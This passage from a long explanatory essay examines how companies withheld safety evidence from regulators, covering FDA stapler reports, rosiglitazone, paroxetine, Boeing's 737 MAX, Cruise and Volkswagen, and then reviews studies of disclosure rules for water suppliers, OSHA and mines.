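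Surgical staplers were an early candidate because they malfunctioned often. A stapler cuts tissue or a blood vessel and seals it in the same movement, and if the seal fails, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was assisting at an appendix operation when a stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. But more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

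For 2016, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the agency's internal database held nearly 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the reports were therefore public. The ratio is less extreme in the FDA's own count for 2011 to 2018, given in KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

| Reports counted | Public database | Internal database |
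|---|---|---|
| Staplers, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Staplers and staples, 2011 to 2018 | About 54,000 (total minus internal reports) | More than 56,000 |

The FDA's count combines reports about staples with reports about staplers. Experts told KFF Health News that these were two names for the same problem. Many failures were therefore in MAUDE, but filed under staples, where a surgeon worried about staplers might not think to look. Kwazneski found nothing because some reports were badly labelled and others were missing.

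ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks down the FDA's total of 109,997 stapler and staple reports since 2011 into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. The programme's rules excluded nearly all deaths, so those reports still went to MAUDE. But MAUDE was missing many reports of non-fatal failures, which could have shown surgeons how the devices tended to go wrong.

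Few outsiders knew that anything was missing. Even Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner in the Exondys 51 dispute, said he had never heard of the programme. Nor had the device specialists at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment safety. ECRI had still put staplers on its annual list of top technology hazards in 2010 and 2017. Outside experts could identify the danger without the internal reports, but they could not see how often manufacturers were reporting it.

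The exemption also had commercial value. Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and ignore the rest. Medtronic, described as the market leader in staplers, used exemptions until July 2017. Ethicon, the other major manufacturer, said it had not used them. If a surgeon compared the two companies in MAUDE, the one that filed every report publicly could look worse for that reason alone, like the honest rival in the invented case of the bank. Nobody has shown that hospitals chose staplers on this basis.

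### What changed after the stapler reports came out

California Healthline's *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers* reports that the FDA announced the review the day after the story appeared. The agency's letter to doctors, *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples*, already contained an analysis of more than 41,000 individual reports, so its staff must have begun work before the story was published. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, published the FDA's reply that staplers were no longer eligible for summary reporting, a change made only the month before. The reporters had been questioning the agency and requesting records since the previous September, so they may have prompted some of this work, but the dates alone cannot prove it.

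Until then, the FDA had placed staplers in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. In May 2019, an advisory panel voted unanimously to move staplers for internal use to a higher class. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) put the change into effect in October 2021. Manufacturers now need the FDA's clearance before selling a new model, and must test whether users can operate it safely. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, was surprised that the FDA had not acted much sooner, since it alone had held the extra reports.

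Under a rule in the same order, the scientific evidence the FDA relies on to move a device to another risk class must be publicly available. The agency therefore could not use the reports it kept in an internal database to make a formal case for stricter rules until it published them.

In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. It also posted the accumulated reports on its website (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). The files contain more than six million records from 1999 to April 2019 (FDA, *MDR Data Files*).

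Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, defended the programme as he closed it, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He argued that it covered well-known risks, often already described in the product's labelling, and freed staff to look for new ones. He added that since 2017 manufacturers had also had to file a public companion report with the number of events in each summary. The FDA says the summaries were not public earlier because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. Neither explanation relies on trade secrets or patients' privacy, and the later release suggests that the agency could have published the data much sooner.

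Outsiders soon used the files. KFF Health News found that dental implants accounted for more than two million of the reported problems. A patient suing the stapler manufacturer Covidien, a division of Medtronic, accused it of hiding the device's true risks. Covidien denied her claims and said the FDA had invited it to file summaries in 2001. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, who noticed that the internal database included deaths despite the instruction to leave them out. She asked whether the FDA had seen this. The FDA says its standard practice is to contact the manufacturer about such entries and require a separate public report if the event was ineligible.

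Surgeons still cannot work out from the released data how often staplers fail, because the files do not include the number of uses. Ten thousand reports would mean a failure rate of 1 percent if surgeons used staplers a million times that year, and 0.1 percent if they used them ten million times. Many failures also go unreported, and the device may not have caused every event that a manufacturer reported. Several commenters on the new rules for staplers asked the FDA to weigh the reports against the very large number of operations. The agency agreed that the benefits counted too, but still judged the old rules insufficient.

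Summary reporting continued after one programme ended. KFF Health News also found separate exemptions for injuries alleged in lawsuits and for deaths recorded in medical registries. One entry in the public database showed a single injury from pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, but the attached spreadsheet, sent only to the FDA, listed 1,175. For a heart device called MitraClip, one filing covered as many as 347 deaths. These reports were technically public, but anyone who counted entries would get a total that was far too low.

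### Rosiglitazone

Stapler reports were too crude to show how often the devices caused harm. Trials can measure a rate of harm, but people can still argue about it for a long time, even when much of the evidence is public. This happened with rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. The drug lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, who already have a raised risk of heart disease, so even a small increase in that risk could outweigh the benefit.

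- **2004:** GSK settled a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, who had accused it of concealing trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. As part of the settlement, it agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public register.
- **2006:** GSK gave the FDA a pooled analysis of its own rosiglitazone trials. Patients on the drug had more heart problems caused by poor blood supply than patients in the comparison groups.
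- **May 2007:** Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician, published a meta-analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had taken many of their trials from GSK's register, and they estimated a substantial increase in heart attacks. The FDA issued a public safety alert the same day.
- **July 2007:** An FDA advisory committee agreed by a large majority that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, then voted by a similarly large majority to keep it on the market. The FDA strengthened the warning on the label later that year.
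- **2010:** A second advisory meeting split several ways between withdrawal, tighter restrictions and stronger warnings. In September the FDA restricted the drug mainly to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines, and European regulators suspended it.
- **2013:** Independent researchers had re-examined the records of a large trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart, and had found no clear increase in heart attacks. The FDA announced that it would lift most of the restrictions, and it removed the remaining special controls in 2015.
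- **2020:** Joshua Wallach and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using data on individual patients that GSK had since agreed to share.

The FDA already had GSK's pooled analysis, and was still reviewing the evidence, when Nissen and Wolski published theirs. A careful agency may reasonably take months over a question this difficult, but patients and doctors were making decisions about the drug meanwhile. Publication led to an alert within a day and a committee vote within about ten weeks. The register made the published analysis possible because outsiders could now pool trials that had never appeared in a journal.

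Nissen and Wolski produced their estimate quickly, but it was fragile. They had only summaries of each trial, so they could not see when each heart attack occurred or check the diagnosis. Most of the trials were short and were not designed to measure heart attacks, which were rare. Critics also objected that the pooling method left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack.

A few corrected diagnoses can change such an estimate substantially. Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug and 60 of them have heart attacks, compared with 45 among 10,000 patients who do not take it. The drug appears to raise the risk by 33 percent. Doctors then re-examine the records, decide that eight of the 60 cases were something else, and find four missed cases in the comparison group. These twelve corrections among 20,000 patients change the totals to 52 and 49 and reduce the apparent increase to 6 percent.

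Wallach and his colleagues supported part of each side's case. They found that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart trouble overall, with the clearest evidence for heart failure, which doctors already knew was a risk. The increase in heart attacks was smaller than in the 2007 meta-analysis and statistically uncertain. Some patients may therefore have given up a useful drug because of a risk the first public estimate exaggerated. But officials had no firm estimate to offer instead, and the dispute narrowed only as researchers gained access to more detailed data.

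Wallach's team also found more heart attacks in the patient-level data than in the published summaries of the same trials. Nissen and Wolski could not have corrected for this in 2007, because they had no way to find the missing cases in a register of summaries.

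## Inquiries into regulators who were kept uninformed

When a company withholds evidence from both the regulator and the public, researchers have no complete file to compare with journal articles. Most of what outsiders know about such cases comes from investigators who could demand internal messages and question employees. Well-documented examples include a drug given to children, an airliner, a driverless taxi and a range of diesel cars.

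### Nine trials of paroxetine in under-18s

GSK sold the antidepressant paroxetine in Britain as Seroxat. It was licensed for adults, but doctors could also prescribe it to teenagers on their own judgement. GSK tested the drug in under-18s in nine trials over eight years, according to Medical News Today, and in May 2003 it gave data from these trials to the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The drug had not relieved depression in this age group, and patients taking it had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour than those on placebo. Healthy Life Essex's *GlaxoSmithKline narrowly escapes criminal prosecution* (2008) reports that the MHRA reviewed the data immediately and advised doctors not to use the drug in under-18s.

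The agency also investigated whether GSK had held the results back. According to *MHRA to let GSK off hook*, a news report that Fiddaman (2008) copied onto a campaigner's blog, the company had known about both problems since 1998, five years before it told the regulator. GSK (2008) denied any delay and said it had informed regulators when it identified a possible increase in risk. It argued that no single trial had shown a meaningful increase, and that the pattern appeared only when all the trials were complete and its staff could look at them together.

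When an event is rare, a drug's effect on it may become clear only when several trials are combined. Suppose nine trials each give the drug to 100 children and a placebo to another 100, and in each trial five children on the drug and two on placebo become suicidal. Chance alone would split seven cases at least that unevenly more than four times in ten, so no single trial looks alarming. The nine trials together have 45 cases on the drug and 18 on placebo, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven only about once in a thousand times.

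But this argument explains a delay in spotting the suicide risk better than a delay in reporting that the drug did not work, because a trial measures improvement in every patient. It also depends on the assumption that only GSK could combine the trial results. If GSK had submitted each trial's results when the trial finished, the MHRA could have combined them itself, perhaps years earlier.

British law did not clearly require companies to give the regulator safety information from uses or trials outside a drug's licensed purposes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (2008) quotes the MHRA's explanation that the legislation was "not sufficiently strong or comprehensive" to cover such information. The regulator therefore had the weakest claim to information about patients for whom it had never assessed the drug.

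The investigation, billed as the largest of its kind in the country, took more than four years. In March 2008 government prosecutors concluded that they had no realistic prospect of a conviction, and the MHRA closed the case. Its chief executive, Kent Woods, still believed that GSK "could and should have reported this information earlier", according to The Independent's *Drugs giant attacked over dangers of anti-depressant drug*. Ministers promised to tighten the law on the day the case closed, according to 4NI's *Laws To Be Tightened After Drugs Ruling* (2008). *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (Jackson, 2009) examines the gaps in a duty of candour that people had assumed drug companies owed the regulator.

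GSK paid nothing in Britain. In the United States, as The Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data* notes, it had already settled New York's 2004 lawsuit over paroxetine by agreeing to post trial summaries online. Nissen and Wolski later used those summaries to study rosiglitazone. A $3 billion US settlement in 2012 covered several drugs, and included GSK's promotion of paroxetine for under-18s and a misleading journal article about one of the nine trials. A doctor who looked for the evidence in a journal would have found that article, and the regulator lacked the information to correct it.

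The harm is hard to measure. GSK reported no suicides in the trials, but doctors kept prescribing the drug to children throughout the delay. Depressed teenagers sometimes attempt suicide without taking any drug, so nobody can say which attempts an earlier warning would have prevented.

### The half of the FAA that did not know

GSK's regulator had no trial results until 2003. In the 737 MAX case, some officials had the crucial fact and others did not. One group of FAA officials decides whether a new airliner meets airworthiness standards, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much extra training pilots of the previous version need. The two groups have different staff and managers, and Boeing had a separate team to inform each. Boeing accepted a detailed account of what happened next in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which prosecutors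 suspended a criminal charge while the company met certain conditions.

Training levels run from A to E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally involves sessions in a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted the MAX to require nothing above Level B so that airlines already flying the older 737 could switch to it cheaply. It estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million. In 2014 a pilot on the team that dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group wrote to a colleague that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise Level B.

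The MAX's larger engines made its nose pitch up in a sharp turn at high speed. Passenger flights do not normally make such turns, but an airliner must handle them to win approval. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. In June 2015 Boeing told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in these turns, at roughly 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20 percent, which includes the speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness officials about the change but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

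In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally chose Level B, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". When an official from the group asked him about the simulator session shortly afterwards, he did not mention what he had found. He then asked the group twice to delete MCAS from its report, saying it worked only outside normal flight. The group agreed and published the report in July 2017, with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. The manuals and training materials for US airlines left it out too.

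On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS activated, killing all 189 people on board. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned only after this crash that MCAS could activate at low speed. The colleague who had received the pilot's message still told an official that he had not known. MCAS also activated on the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The United States grounded the fleet three days later.

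It is disputed how many of these deaths resulted from the deception. Prosecutors wrote only that MCAS may have played a role in the crashes, and their charge concerned training and manuals. The officials who judged airworthiness knew about the wider speed range and still approved the aircraft. If Boeing had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the manuals would have covered MCAS and pilots might have trained in simulators, but this alone would not have changed the software. Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw the case, nevertheless ruled in 2022 that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime. Their families also considered the official account too limited. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, 2024), a court filing on behalf of several families, adds allegations to the 55 facts that Boeing and the government had agreed on.

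Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.51 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of the crash victims and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine equalled the training cost that Boeing had hoped to avoid. Hiding evidence is profitable on average whenever the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery is less than the amount saved, so a fine equal to the saving deters only a company that is certain it will be caught. The top of the sentencing range was $487.2 million, twice the actual fine, which would deter only a company that expected to be caught at least half the time. The compensation was far larger, but Boeing owed it because two aircraft had crashed and the rest were grounded, and would have owed none of it for the same deception if neither had crashed.

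Prosecutors decided against appointing an independent monitor, partly because other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the change to MCAS. Those disclosures support the view that the company as a whole did not set out to deceive the agency, but they did not help the pilots, because nobody at the FAA passed the information on to the group that needed it.

In 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. The company then agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for further payments and commitments, and O'Connor dismissed the case that November. A jury had acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so neither the company nor any employee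 was convicted.

### Cruise and the video that was supposed to speak for itself

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed Cruise's response from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

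A Cruise engineer worked out from technical data that the taxi had moved again, and posted this on an internal channel at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company began briefing officials. But senior managers cared most about correcting the first news stories, which had wrongly blamed the taxi for the original collision, and they decided not to amend the company's public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, and showed them a video that ended at that point.

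Cruise planned to be more open with officials, but only by showing them a 45-second video of the whole accident and waiting for questions. In notes for a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, staff described the taxi's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, internet problems kept interrupting the video, the presenter at one point stopped it and did not restart it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the taxi, had a similar meeting an hour later, and its officials insisted afterwards that they had never seen the dragging. Some employees told the law firm they had heard that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the officials had not noticed.

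On the same day, Cruise showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies and discussed the dragging with them. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, Cruise had told some officials and not others. The DMV, which could take the taxis off the road, was among those it had not told.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and describe what happened before, during and after it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon and filed its written report an hour later, but the report left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it said he did not know about the dragging. A lawyer who did know suggested changes to his draft but did not add the dragging. In the second report, due ten days after the crash, Cruise wrote that it had no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

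Cruise believed it owed the DMV no written description because, as it understood the rules, the state's accident form applied to vehicles with a testing permit, and this taxi was operating under one for commercial service. The DMV therefore depended on what people told it in a meeting. The British rules on paroxetine had a similar weakness, because the regulator's right to information depended on a category in the licence and had little to do with how serious the danger was.

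The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician. The DMV, which heard about it from another agency, asked Cruise for a full video on 10 October, received one on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. NHTSA's staff had found the dragging in the video that Cruise sent them, and the agency opened an investigation on 16 October. The written report alone would have misled them. Raw evidence is harder to slant than a summary, but it only helps if agency staff review all of it.

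Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), an expert on the law of automated driving, points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. But Cruise later admitted, in settling a criminal charge, that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept wording in a settlement that they would contest at trial, but this admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent fault in an internet connection.

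The settlement cost Cruise $500,000. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* it paid another $1.5 million and corrected four crash reports, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing the permit hurt Cruise more, since it stopped operating and cut a large part of its workforce. The case is unusual because one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension was Cruise's failure to inform it.

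The omission put other people at risk, though it did not cause the pedestrian's injuries, which she suffered before anyone briefed an official. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should ground its taxis until they could improve the software's ability to detect a person underneath the vehicle. Managers decided that one rare event did not justify this, and the taxis kept running in San Francisco for another three weeks. If the DMV had known the full facts, it might have grounded them on the first day.

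### Volkswagen's clean test results

Volkswagen gave US regulators test results that were accurate in the laboratory but did not show how much its diesel cars polluted on the road. Officials measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected these conditions and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. US law bans such software, known as a defeat device, and requires manufacturers applying for approval to describe any function that weakens the controls.

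The study that exposed it began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits on nitrogen oxides, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. The ICCT chose diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were tighter, and hired a team at West Virginia University. The team received about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

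ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how engineers fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the cars on rollers at a state laboratory to compare the same car indoors and outdoors.

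WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, averaged at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. The BMW's result made it much less likely that the equipment was faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

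The team presented its findings at a public meeting in San Diego in spring 2014, and staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attended. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December without explaining the real cause. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the team submitted its final report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California officials that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither those tests nor the tests on cars already in use had revealed a problem. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software was built to pass them.

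According to ICCT, about half a million of these cars were on sale in the United States between 2009 and 2016. ICCT links nitrogen oxides to asthma in children and chronic lung disease. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. If every car covered 12,000 miles a year at between 5 and 35 times the limit, together they emitted between 1,700 and 14,000 tonnes a year more than allowed. Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that excess emissions in the United States up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. Nobody can identify the people who died, but most of them had probably never bought a Volkswagen, so buyers had little reason of their own to investigate.

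The case began with a project that cost less than two new luxury cars. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to the much larger cost of buying back and repairing cars.

### Permission that rests on a false premise

Selective publication of the antidepressant trials misled doctors but not the FDA, which had the failed trials when it approved the drugs. When the regulator is uninformed, its review goes wrong, and everyone who relies on it repeats the error. For example, airlines trained their pilots as the FAA's report required, and drivers bought diesels that the government had certified as clean.

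A regulator's approval can become uninformative when companies hide safety evidence. Suppose half of the products submitted to a regulator are safe, and that with full evidence it approves 90 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. An approved product then has an 82 percent chance of being safe. If the makers of unsafe products hide their bad results, the regulator approves safe and unsafe products equally often, and the chance falls to 50 percent, the same as before the review. Buyers who don't know about the hidden results still assume 82 percent, so they may take fewer precautions than they would with a product that no regulator had examined.

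Confidentiality does not correct a false account, because the regulator receives it in private and passes it on with its own authority, and it may even remove a chance of correction. If Boeing's description of MCAS for the airworthiness officials had been public, a pilot, an airline or another FAA employee could have compared it with the training report and noticed the difference, but only by reading a long technical file closely enough to see why the speed range mattered. Publication would have helped even less with Volkswagen, because its laboratory results would have misled the public just as they misled the EPA. To expose that deception, someone had to measure the cars again in conditions the company did not control.

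The four cases show that keeping a regulator uninformed can cause severe harm before any outsider has a reason to ask questions. They cannot show which pattern does more harm overall. A crash can kill hundreds of people in a few minutes, whereas a slightly exaggerated drug benefit has a small effect on each of a very large number of prescriptions.

### How concealment comes to light

| Case | When the company's staff knew | When the uninformed officials learned | What brought it out |
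|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 1998, according to a news report; later, according to GSK | May 2003 | GSK gave the MHRA its trial data |
| 737 MAX | November 2016 | After the crash of October 2018 | The investigation of the crash |
| Cruise | Early on 3 October 2023 | Within two weeks | Other officials, a news story and Cruise's own video |
| Volkswagen | By the first affected models, sold from 2009 | Road results in 2014, an admission in September 2015 | Road tests by outside engineers |

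Officials did not uncover the problem in any of these cases by checking the developer's application. NHTSA came closest, with Cruise's video, but it was already examining a widely reported accident. Concealment lasted longest where the harm was scattered or easy to blame on something else. Volkswagen's lasted for years because a slight increase in a city's air pollution is hard to notice. Cruise's omission lasted only days, since police, firefighters and a city politician had their own sources of information.

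These cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can study a concealment that succeeded. Suppose companies hide 1,000 hazards from regulators, of which 100 lead to conspicuous disasters and 900 do scattered harm. If investigators uncover 90 cases from each group, half of the known cases will involve a disaster, although only a tenth of all the concealments led to one. Anyone who generalised from the known cases would overestimate the typical harm and be unaware of the other 820 cases. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem with antidepressants because the FDA's reviews gave them every trial on a defined list of drugs, including drugs that had caused no scandal.

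The sample may also be unfair to regulators. When an official notices a missing test and demands it before approving a product, that prevents a scandal, and the record usually stays in the agency's files. Inquiries concentrate on failures, so they provide little evidence of how often officials catch omissions in time.

Emissions are one of the few areas where someone has searched a whole industry without waiting for an accident. After the Volkswagen case, ICCT analysed tests of European diesel cars built before the European Union introduced road testing in 2017. Between 77 and 100 percent of the results, depending on the group of tests, were high enough to suggest a prohibited defeat device. These results are weaker evidence than a confession, and some manufacturers may have had lawful explanations, but Volkswagen was evidently far from the only company worth checking. Such a search is possible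 because anyone can hire a car and measure its exhaust. Outsiders could not have checked GSK's account of paroxetine in the same way without giving the drug to hundreds more children.

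## Experiments with publicity and with independent auditors

The inquiries into Boeing, Volkswagen and the others each explain what went wrong at one company. They cannot show whether the company would have behaved better if more people had seen its safety records, or if someone else had collected them. Economists have looked for places where either who saw the records or who collected them changed while almost everything else stayed the same.

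Publicity and auditor independence are separate causes. Publicity shows the same evidence to more people, while independence changes who produces the evidence and so perhaps its accuracy. Either can occur without the other, as when a factory publishes flattering measurements by an auditor it pays, or when an auditor it did not choose sends accurate measurements privately to an official.

### Water violations that the state already knew about

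American water suppliers test their own water and must report violations of federal standards to the state. In 1996 Congress required them to tell their customers as well, in a yearly report that lists the contaminants found and any violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households, while smaller ones could publish it in a newspaper or post it in a public place. The first reports went out in 1999 and covered 1998.

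The state already had the information in these reports, so they are a good test of publicity. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger suppliers committed 30 to 44 percent fewer violations because they had to mail the reports, and 40 to 57 percent fewer of the more severe health violations. According to *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, their summary of the research, the larger suppliers had previously averaged about one violation every two years. The reduction would make that about one every three years.

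Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers feared a political reaction. Customers could not change suppliers without moving house, and those who switched to bottled water would barely reduce a supplier's sales. The suppliers also did not seem to learn anything from the reports, since they already had to monitor violations for the state.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) later repeated the study for the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, using records of 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They paired suppliers that had to do more to publicise their reports with similar suppliers in the size category just below, and compared how violations changed in each group. Having to publish their reports reduced health-based violations by about 33 percent among suppliers with more than 500 customers. For every 1,000 such suppliers,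 this would mean about 80 violations a year instead of 119.

Mailing added less than the Massachusetts results had suggested. Baker and colleagues found a small extra benefit from mailing reports and none from posting them on the internet when they used one method, and the opposite when they used another. The effect of publishing lasted until at least 2001. But it disappeared in one version of the analysis that left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may account for much of it.

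Baker and colleagues also changed their minds about the cause, and now think it more likely that having to report taught staff to run their systems better. If suppliers had been responding to public pressure, the improvement would probably have depended on customers' income, education, race or politics, but it did not in any consistent way. If staff did learn from reporting, publicity contributed little, and a private report to the state in the same format might have worked equally well.

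The timing suggests otherwise, because violations had already fallen in 1998, before the first reports appeared in July 1999. Complaints from readers and lessons from compiling a report could not have caused that early improvement, but managers who knew that their 1998 violations would be published had a reason to prevent them. The smallest suppliers also had to compile reports and provide them on request, yet the larger ones improved more. Both facts suggest that suppliers improved because they expected an audience, although staff who expect readers may also work harder to learn.

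The violation records are imperfect. A federal audit found that states correctly reported only about 76 percent of health-based violations to the EPA. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts systems between 1993 and 2003, found that some suppliers avoided violations of the main rule on bacteria by taking extra samples. If such a rule allows 5 percent of samples to fail, a supplier with three failures in 40 samples has broken it, but 20 more clean samples reduce the failure rate to exactly 5 percent. Both the state and the customers then see a supplier that complied, although the water is no cleaner.

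Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to collect paper records from every supplier. They did check whether suppliers had swapped one hazard for another, because disinfectants that kill microbes also create by-products that may cause cancer. By-product violations did not rise, but they were rare to begin with, and some by-products were not regulated until after the study period.

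### One employer's fine and its neighbours' behaviour

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violators. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* reports that the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000 and that the releases went to local media and trade publications. OSHA already knew about every violation because its own inspectors had found them.

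The threshold created a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study what happened at other workplaces. Without it, any difference might simply have reflected the kinds of places where serious violations occur. The sample covered 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit, in *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

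After an OSHA press release, other employers complied much better and their workers had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study*, a report in the building trade press, reports that compliance improved by 73 percent and that nearby facilities improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

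Publicity still depends on inspections, because every release described violations that an inspector had found, and employers would have little to fear from publicity if inspections stopped. Johnson's result concerns how an agency uses the findings it already has. If OSHA had kept the same findings to itself, it would have lost most of their effect on employers it never visited.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from workers. Workers can compare a news report with conditions in their own factory, then complain, bargain or leave. People who take a medicine or use an AI model can seldom observe the hazard as directly, and they seldom have an organisation to act for them. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research that even in workplaces, the effect may shrink as unions and local newspapers decline.

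Press releases about the worst offenders also give the public a selective record, in this case biased towards bad news. They may deter violations very well, but a job-seeker could not use them to compare two employers whose fines were both below $40,000.

### Mine-safety records repeated for investors

Another American law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already public, so Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) could study the effect of repeating public information where investors would see it.

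Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody reports that for 151 registered owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. In an earlier summary, Christensen and colleagues put both reductions at about 11 percent and reported signs that productivity also fell, possibly because of the safer work.

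Investors appear to have noticed records they had previously overlooked. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face an immediate threat. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $7.8 million, so managers had a financial reason to prevent such orders.

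The comparison is weaker than Johnson's because Congress did not choose the registered companies at random, and they may have differed from other mine owners in ways that also affected safety. The law came a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people, and large companies may have been under more pressure to improve afterwards for reasons unrelated to their financial reports.

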